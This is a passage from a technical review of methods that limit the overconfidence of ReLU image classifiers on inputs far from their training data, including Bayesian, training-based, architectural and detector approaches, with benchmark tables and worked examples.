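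The benefit was smaller for ordinary unfamiliar images, which stay inside the pixel box, where the limit doesn't apply. With the last-layer method, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. For the digit classifier, confidence on handwritten letters fell from 82.3% to 70.2% and the AUROC rose from 89.2% to 92.0%. The method mostly lowered confidence without greatly changing which images had the highest confidence.

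### Adding infinitely many features

Confidence falls to the minimum far from the data if the variance of the logits grows faster than α². *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, by the same three researchers, achieves this by adding a random function with mean zero to each logit.

In one dimension, we can build this function from ReLUs of the form max(0, x − c), with corners c spread evenly from zero to infinity and independent random output weights. At a distance x from zero, only the ReLUs with c < x are on, and each contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)². In the limit of infinitely many, infinitely closely spaced ReLUs, the total is

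σ² × ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3

where σ² controls the overall size. Each ReLU's variance eventually grows only quadratically, but more ReLUs switch on as x increases, which adds the extra power. With finitely many ReLUs, growth would become quadratic again beyond the last corner. A mirror-image set covers negative values, and for inputs with several features the method averages the variances over the features.

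The variance now grows like α³, so z shrinks like 1/√α and confidence tends to 50% for two classes and 1/K for K classes. The published proof relies on approximations, but counting how often each class has the largest logit gives the same limit. Far from the data, the added random functions dominate the logits. They are independent and have the same distribution for every class, so each class has the largest logit equally often.

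The table shows both methods applied to the example network along (0.6, 0.2), with a standard deviation of 1 for the output weights and σ² = 1 for the added function. For simplicity, the calculation adds one random function to the gap between the logits and uses the approximation from step 3.

| Scale α | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | With infinitely many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 67.7% | 67.6% |
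| 5 | 98.2% | 85.8% | 82.3% |
| 8.63 | 99.9% | 87.4% | 81.3% |
| 34.53 | Above 99.9999% | 88.2% | 72.7% |
| 1,000 | Above 99.9999% | 88.3% | 55.2% |

Confidence still rises at first and then falls slowly. The theorem on uniform confidence applies only in the limit, so confidence can be high at moderate distances. A larger σ² would make confidence fall sooner but also add uncertainty near the training data.

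The researchers shift and scale the inputs so that the training data lies near zero, where the added function has almost no variance. They can therefore add the function to an existing Bayesian network without retraining. Each prediction needs one extra pass through the network, one variance calculation per layer and some additional random numbers. This adds little computation compared with the many passes that Bayesian averaging requires, although an ordinary classifier needs only one pass.

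In experiments with scaled test images from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, confidence reached the minimum at fairly small scales. Distance in pixel space is a poor guide for ordinary unfamiliar images, so the researchers also placed random functions on the hidden layers' outputs. The table shows the false positive rate at 95% true positives, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
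|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 28.4% | 34.9% | 17.6% | 71.9% |
| Ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Bayesian last layer | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| Extension, tuned on familiar images | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| Extension, tuned with noise images as well | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The improvement on MNIST is large, but on CIFAR-100 the best version still accepts 63% of unfamiliar images. Tuning with noise improved detection on all four datasets but slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. The researchers explain that each layer has only one setting for the size of its random function, so it can't produce both high variance on unfamiliar images and low variance on nearby training images.

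### Uncertainty about the hidden layers

The last-layer method includes no uncertainty about the hidden layers. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, study that uncertainty in networks that predict a number instead of a class. They draw 200,000 random candidates for the weights of a single hidden layer. For each candidate, they calculate the exact distribution of predictions that results from uncertainty in the output weights. They then combine these distributions, counting more heavily the candidates that explain the training data better.

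A last-layer method corresponds to keeping only one candidate. In several of the settings tested with 10 inputs, up to 98% of the candidates contributed noticeably to the prediction. The combined distribution often had several peaks, so a Gaussian around one trained network would have missed much of the uncertainty. In some settings with more inputs, a single candidate often dominated when the number of training examples was close to the number of hidden units.

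A random selection of candidates may leave out much better ones, so Fisher and Marzouk also constructed 1,000 candidates designed to fit the training data equally well. These still made different predictions for new inputs. The combined uncertainty did not shrink when the training set, the number of inputs and the width of the network grew in proportion.

The experiments used small networks and artificial data, and they didn't scale inputs without limit. Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that a denser set of candidates could fill the gaps between the peaks, but a single candidate would still understate the uncertainty. They suggest that even the full Bayesian prediction, with its greater uncertainty, may be poorly calibrated, because it can depend heavily on the distribution assumed for the weights before training.

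## Training methods and architectures that limit confidence far from the data

Bayesian methods and temperature scaling adjust an already trained classifier. Other methods change the training or the architecture. Some of these lower confidence only on the kinds of image used to train or test them, while others provably keep confidence low far from the data.

### Training on noise

The paper that proves the far-away theorem also proposes two training methods. The simpler one, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images to the training data and penalises confidence on them. Hein and colleagues minimise the sum

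average of −ln p_y(x) over training images x + λ × average of ln(max_k p_k(z)) over noise images z

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, where y is the correct class of x. The second term is lowest when every class has probability 1/K. With λ set to 1, half of the images in each training batch are noise. Unlike retraining with an extra class for fooling images, this method adds no output to the network.

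Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) penalises confidence at the worst point near each noise image. The second term becomes

λ × average of [the maximum of ln(max_k p_k(u)) over all u within 0.3 of z in every pixel]

To approximate this maximum, ACET runs 40 steps of the adversarial noise search before each update, a fifth as many as the test attack.

| Training data | Test error: ordinary | Test error: CEDA | Test error: ACET | Confidence on adversarial noise: ordinary | Confidence: CEDA | Confidence: ACET |
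|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.50% | 3.52% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.74% | 32.24% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

On unaltered noise, both methods reduce confidence to the minimum on all four datasets, but the test noise is of the same kind as the training noise. On the three colour datasets, the search still finds points within 0.3 of the noise images where the CEDA network is highly confident. ACET removes nearly all of these points with almost no loss of accuracy. On MNIST, CEDA is enough, and both methods slightly increase the error.

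Neither method trains on real unfamiliar images, and their effect on such images is uneven.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Confidence: ordinary | Confidence: CEDA | Confidence: ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 49.2% | 10.5% | 10.1% |
| MNIST | Clothing | 65.4% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |
| SVHN | Classrooms | 72.2% | 36.4% | 14.8% |
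| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 55.1% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Confidence falls most on images that look least like the training images, so a network can learn to reject noise without learning to reject letters or CIFAR-100 photographs. Outlier exposure addresses this by training the network to give low confidence on a large collection of real photographs instead of noise.

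### Scaling images after ACET

Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling attack on the networks trained with ACET, with the same 99.9% threshold and the same clipping.

| Training data | Median α: ordinary | Median α: ACET | Clipped images above 95% confidence: ordinary | Clipped images: ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0·10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
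| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

ACET only postpones the overconfidence, as the theorem implies for a ReLU network. On MNIST, inputs must be scaled by a factor of 3·10¹⁵ to reach 99.9% confidence. This confidence requires a logit lead of about 9.1, so the lead grows by an average of only 3·10⁻¹⁵ per unit of scale. The network is practically flat along such a ray, and rounding errors may account for part of the eventual rise.

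The CIFAR-100 network shows that behaviour inside and outside the pixel box can change independently. ACET did not raise this network's median α, yet none of its clipped images exceeded 95% confidence. On SVHN, half of the clipped images still did. If Hein and colleagues clipped at roughly the median α, the SVHN images are again almost white, and the even split would suggest that the network's confidence on a white image is close to 95%.

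### Radial basis function networks

For a guarantee that holds at any distance, the logits must stop pulling apart. Hein and colleagues prove that they do in a radial basis function network with one bell-shaped unit at each training image x_i:

f_k(x) = the sum over i of w_ki · exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²)

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training image. Every exponential is then at most exp(−γr²). The difference between two logits is therefore at most S·exp(−γr²), where S is the largest sum of |w_ki − w_li| over i for any two classes k and l. If this is no more than ln(1 + Kε), softmax gives every class a probability within ε of 1/K. Solving for the distance gives

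r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln[S / ln(1 + Kε)]

With ten classes, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee limits confidence to at most 11%. It starts at a distance of 2.64 when S = 100 and at only 4.02 when S is a million, because the distance depends on the weights through a logarithm. The width of the bells matters much more. Widening them by setting γ = 0.01 increases the two distances to 26.4 and 40.2. The second exceeds the 28-unit diagonal of the MNIST box, so with S at a million the guarantee would cover no valid image.

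The result doesn't depend on how the weights were trained, but it covers only this shallow design. Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

### Combining a classifier with density models

A year later, Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained such a guarantee by leaving the ReLU classifier in place and mixing its output with a uniform distribution. They call the method certified certain uncertainty (CCU). It estimates two densities, d_in for training images and d_out for a broad background of other images. If q_k is the classifier's own softmax probability, the combined probability is

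p_k(x) = [q_k(x)·d_in(x) + (1/K)·d_out(x)] / [d_in(x) + d_out(x)]

This version weights the two sources equally, as in their experiments. The output is essentially the classifier's where the training density is much higher than the background density, and close to 1/K for every class where it is much lower. Mixing alone doesn't change the predicted label, because the class with the largest probability stays the same.

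Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. More powerful density models exist, but their values far from the data are hard to control. With Gaussians, we only need to make the background components wider than the training components. Meinke and Hein enforce this at every training step by keeping each background width at least twice the largest training width. The ratio R = d_in/d_out then tends to zero far away, and since

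p_k(x) ≤ (1/K) · [1 + (K − 1)R]

confidence tends to 1/K, whatever the ReLU network outputs.

They also prove that, for any ε, confidence is at most (1 + ε)/K beyond a distance that can be calculated from the fitted mixtures. The calculation is simplest with one Gaussian of each kind and a shared centre. If their widths are σ and θ and their peak heights a and b, the guarantee starts at the distance

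[θ / √(θ²/σ² − 1)] · √(2·ln[(K − 1)a/(εb)])

With 784 dimensions, ten classes, θ = 2σ and ε = 0.1, the formula places the border 38.2σ from the centre. This is sensible because a typical draw from the training Gaussian is 28σ from the centre and a typical draw from the background is 56σ. The general formula, as printed, lacks the factor 2 under the root and would give 27σ here, which is too short. This omission does not affect the limit itself.

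CCU also guarantees a limit on confidence throughout a ball around any image, because d_in has a computable upper bound within the ball and d_out has a computable lower bound. Meinke and Hein tested this on 200 images of uniform noise. For each image, they computed the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays at or below 1.1/K. For each of the other methods, they then searched the same balls for images with high confidence, using 500 gradient steps and 50 restarts. They counted an attack as successful if confidence exceeded the median on familiar test images.

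| Training data | Test error: ordinary | Test error: CCU | Attack success: ordinary | Attack success: outlier exposure | Attack success: ACET | Attack success: CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5% | 0.6% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.8% | 4.9% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN | 2.9% | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 5.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
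| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 25.9% | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 0% |

CCU's perfect score was expected because the test uses only balls in which CCU can't fail. The informative results are that outlier exposure failed so completely and that ACET, which has no guarantee, nearly matched CCU. Meinke and Hein conclude that CCU doesn't reduce accuracy, which is fair for four of the datasets, but on CIFAR-100 the error rose by 2.6 percentage points.

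The guarantee adds little on natural unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC was 87.3% for the ordinary network, 95.3% with outlier exposure and 94.2% with CCU. Both methods used the same large set of background photographs in training, which probably explains most of the gain. ACET used those photographs too, but reached only 86.9%. It forces low confidence across a wide neighbourhood of each background image, which may make it harder for the network to learn the finer differences between the background and the training classes.

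### A certified detector

Gaussian mixtures are too crude to certify images that lie close to the training data. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, replace them with a second, small ReLU network that estimates the probability s(x) that an image is familiar. They call the combination ProoD. Its output has the same form as CCU's:

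p_k(x) = q_k(x)·s(x) + (1/K)·[1 − s(x)], with s(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−g(x))]

Here g is the detector's single output. Every weight in the detector's last layer must be negative, so each is written as −exp(h), and training adjusts h.

Far along a ray βx, the outputs of the detector's last hidden layer equal βUx + d, with a fixed matrix U and vector d. These outputs come from ReLUs, so they can't be negative, and none can keep decreasing as β grows. If Ux isn't zero, at least one must therefore grow without limit. The sign restriction makes its weight negative, so g tends to minus infinity, s tends to 0, and every class probability tends to 1/K. The same growth in outer linear regions makes ordinary ReLU classifiers overconfident.

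The condition Ux ≠ 0 excludes some directions, such as those that have no effect on the output of the detector's first layer. Meinke and colleagues report that the condition held in every case they checked.

We can add a detector to the example network with seven regions by setting g = 3 − h1 − h2 − h3. Along the ray through (0.6, 0.2), confidence is then 66.7% at α = 1, rises to about 78% near α = 2.5, and falls to 63.0% at α = 5 and 51.0% at α = 8.63. The original network reaches 99.9% confidence at α = 8.63.

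ProoD's other guarantee concerns small changes to an unfamiliar image. Since q_k can't exceed 1, confidence is at most 1/K + s·(K − 1)/K, so an upper limit on s also limits confidence. Meinke and colleagues obtain one by interval bound propagation, which carries the lowest and highest value each pixel may take through the detector. At each layer, the highest possible value of a unit combines positive weights with the highest inputs and negative weights with the lowest. They train the detector on these upper limits for background images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.01. They then hold the detector fixed and train the classifier, which can have any architecture.

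The next table compares CIFAR-10 classifiers on images of house numbers. The attack changes each pixel by at most 0.01 to maximise confidence. GOOD, the method from *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, applies interval bounds to the whole classifier. The table shows one of its two tested settings. ATOM is another method that trains on hard background images.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
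|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD gives a guarantee without losing accuracy. Even if an attacker altered every house number in the worst possible way within the limit, a random CIFAR-10 image would receive higher confidence than a random altered house number at least 53.3% of the time. The actual attack lowered the rate almost to this bound, so the bound is tight. However, 53.3% is hardly better than guessing, and on CIFAR-100 the guarantee for house numbers was only 19.7%. The guarantee was higher, at 57.5% to 67.4%, for a classifier of nine types of animal tested on photographs of flowers, aircraft and cars. Meinke and colleagues state that no current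 method gives a useful guarantee for the false positive rate at 95% true positives.

The detector alone reached only 72.6% on unaltered house numbers, with a guarantee of 65.6%. The combination works better on natural images because the classifier, trained with outlier exposure, already has low confidence on most of them. The detector matters when an attack has raised the classifier's confidence.

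ACET's 4.6% and its near-perfect defence against adversarial noise look inconsistent, but they come from tests with different networks, training images and attacks. A network trained to have uniform confidence on background images can have a gradient of exactly zero there, and an attack that follows the gradient then can't make progress. Meinke and colleagues therefore used several starting points, including a lower-contrast copy of the image, and added an attack that needs no gradient. They found that both ACET and ATOM were much less robust than an earlier study had claimed.

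### Flattening the outer regions

The methods so far add something to a ReLU classifier. Another option is to choose activations that make the classifier constant far away. A tent activation outputs max(0, w − |t|), which rises to a peak of w at t = 0 and is zero beyond −w and w. We can also write it as

ReLU(t + w) − 2·ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − w)

A tent network is therefore a ReLU network, so the far-away theorem covers it, but it does not meet the theorem's condition that no two rows of the slope matrix V are identical. Along almost every ray, the input of every first-layer unit eventually exceeds w in absolute value, so all these units output zero, the logits become constant, and V is all zeros. This follows from the architecture and does not have to be enforced in training.

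If we replace the ReLUs in the example network with tents with w = 2 and keep the weights, confidence along (0.6, 0.2) peaks at 93.5% at α = 3.33, then falls, and is exactly 50% from α = 10 onwards. The label changes to B because a tent is highest at zero, so a real network would need new weights. The maximum inside the pixel box is still 88.1%. The 50% also depends on the output biases. When all hidden units are zero, the biases alone determine the logits, and a bias of 7 for one class would give every distant input 99.9% confidence in that class.

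Kardan and Stanley proposed competitive output units as a remedy for overgeneralisation. The method changes only the last layer. Each class has several output units, and the units of all classes compete in one softmax. The training target splits the probability equally among the units of the correct class. A class's score is the product of its units' probabilities, rescaled so that this equal split gives a score of 1. Because the units start from different random weights, the hope is that they agree only near the training data.

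Their behaviour far along a ray follows from the proof of the theorem. In the final linear region, one unit's logit normally grows faster than all the others, so its probability tends to one and every other unit's tends to zero. Each class has more than one unit, so the product for every class tends to zero. Suppose the winning class has two units whose logits differ by 0.2α, and all other units have negligible probability. The class score is then 0.99 at α = 1, 0.07 at α = 20 and 0.0002 at α = 50. An input with a low score for every class can be rejected.

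This works only if the scores are not divided by their total to make them add up to 1 again. That division is equivalent to applying softmax to the sum of each class's logits, which brings back the overconfidence. The argument also doesn't cover inputs at moderate distances, where the units may still agree.

### Layer normalisation

Many current networks already use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's n values so that they form a vector of length at most √n. If every path from input to output passes through such a layer, the logits of a network with fixed weights can't grow without limit.

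Training could still choose weights that make this limit huge. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. They use the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), which measures how strongly training on x′ changes the output at x. In this setting, the average output over random starting weights is

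Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

where X and Y are the training inputs and targets. For fully connected ReLU networks without normalisation, they prove that some training sets make this average grow without limit. With a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network, Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C, and the average output is bounded for every finite training set.

A standard kernel argument gives the bound

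|average output| ≤ max|y| · √(C·n/λ)

where n is now the number of training examples and λ the smallest eigenvalue of Θ(X, X), which must be positive. The published formula instead puts max|y| under the root and n outside. It can't hold for arbitrarily large targets, because doubling every target doubles the prediction, but boundedness itself isn't in doubt.

Their Proposition 3.4 shows why the theorem needs assumptions about training. Networks with layer normalisation that minimise the training loss can have arbitrarily large outputs. Each of these networks may be bounded, but no single bound covers them all. The guarantee therefore depends on which weights gradient descent finds, as well as on the architecture.

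In experiments with finite networks, the predictions of those without normalisation continued in a straight line beyond the training range, while the predictions of those with it soon levelled off. Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins from smaller proteins and tested them on larger ones. R² on the larger proteins was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without, compared with 0.60 and 0.58 on proteins of familiar size. They add that a bounded prediction can be wrong, for example when a linear trend continues beyond the training range.

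These results concern predicted numbers. In a classifier, bounded logits can still mean near-certain confidence, as they can with tanh units.

Normalising the example network's three hidden values before the output layer stops confidence from approaching 100% along a ray, but doesn't bring it near 50%. With normalisation, confidence at (0.6, 0.2) is 98.6%. From α = 1.25 onwards, h3 is zero and the other two values grow in proportion, so the normalised values stop changing and confidence stays at 96.1%. Multiplying the output weights by ten would raise this constant level above 99.9999%.

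### Recent detectors on natural images and under attack

Much recent work adds a separate score for detecting unfamiliar images and leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) builds such a score from a trained network's internal values. For each channel of the last convolutional layers, the method records the highest and lowest value across the image and the fraction of positions where the channel is active. It also uses the features from the layer before the logits.

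They then divide the training images of each class into clusters and note the range of every recorded value within each cluster. The ranges for each cluster form a box. The score of a new image is either the number of its values that fall outside the closest box of the predicted class or the total distance by which they fall outside it. Another version averages the scores over all classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities.

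The table compares the averaged distance version with ordinary softmax confidence on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. "Far" datasets include textures and house numbers, and "near" datasets contain objects similar to the training classes.

| Training data | Far AUROC: softmax | Far AUROC: boxes | Near AUROC: softmax | Near AUROC: boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 95.1% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
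| CIFAR-100 | 77.8% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 90.1% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 84.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 85.2% | 95.1% | 76.0% | 77.9% |

The method considerably improves detection of far datasets but barely helps with near ones. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ImageNet images, it also accepts 68.0% of images from the near datasets, slightly more than softmax confidence does (65.7%). It helps more on a vision transformer, where a version that counts exceeded ranges raises near AUROC from 73.5% to 82.3%.

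Rankings also change with the architecture, so good results on one network are weak evidence about another. ASH, a method that modifies a network's activations, had a far AUROC on ImageNet of 95.7% with a convolutional network but 51.6% with the transformer ViT-B/16.

Yahiaoui and colleagues prove that, for a fully connected ReLU network, the set of inputs inside a box is bounded exactly when the rank of the first weight matrix equals the input dimension. When this condition holds, an input scaled up without limit must eventually leave the box. They say the condition almost always holds, because first layers usually have more units than the input has dimensions. That is doubtful for images, since a classifier of 784-pixel digits can't meet the condition if its first layer has fewer than 784 units.

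The image version also loses this guarantee because it normalises the recorded values, which makes the score less sensitive to overall scale. Far along a ray, the normalised values approach fixed limits, and the construction does not ensure that these limits lie outside the boxes.

OpenOOD consists of natural image collections, so its scores don't measure how well a detector works against a deliberate search for images that fool it. In 2019, Meinke and Hein tested a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average of each class. It separated uniform noise from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 100.0%, but when they searched near the noise images for ones that fooled it, the AUROC fell to 0.0%. ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with a small change to the image, fell from 98.8% to 0.0%. Both methods are still baselines in the 2026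 comparison.

The underlying classifiers also remain unsafe. The comparison includes ViT-B/16, the architecture that Gupta and colleagues fooled with almost entirely black images. The box score might flag such images because it uses more than the final probabilities, but testing this properly would require an attack on the score itself. The version that counts exceeded ranges changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. A search like SPOOF, which needs only the score, would be a better test of it than a gradient attack, whose failure would prove little.

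### Robustness near training images

A classifier can have low confidence far from the data and still mislabel a slightly altered training image. This is true of CCU and ProoD, which both combine the classifier's probabilities with a uniform distribution and so keep the classes in the same order. If a small change to a picture of a dog makes the underlying classifier rank "cat" first, the combined model does too. Meinke and colleagues aim only to prevent small changes from making the model confident on unfamiliar images. They don't seek robustness on familiar images because it usually reduces accuracy.

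Robustness near the data doesn't produce low confidence far away either. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, changes the weights of a ReLU network but leaves it piecewise linear, so the theorem still applies.

We can also change either property without affecting the other. The clipping layer described earlier changes a network's output only outside the pixel box, so every adversarial example inside the box still works. Conversely, we can add a narrow bump to one logit of a ReLU network beside a single training image, which can flip the label there without changing the network's output anywhere else.

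In trained networks, the two properties can still influence each other. Hein and colleagues did not use adversarial examples in ACET training, yet it lowered average confidence on them from 100.0% to 36.9% on SVHN and to 63.3% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, confidence stayed above 85%. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was too small to be useful for detection (AUROC 51.2%). Part of the drop in confidence may only mean that the attack worked less well on a flatter network.
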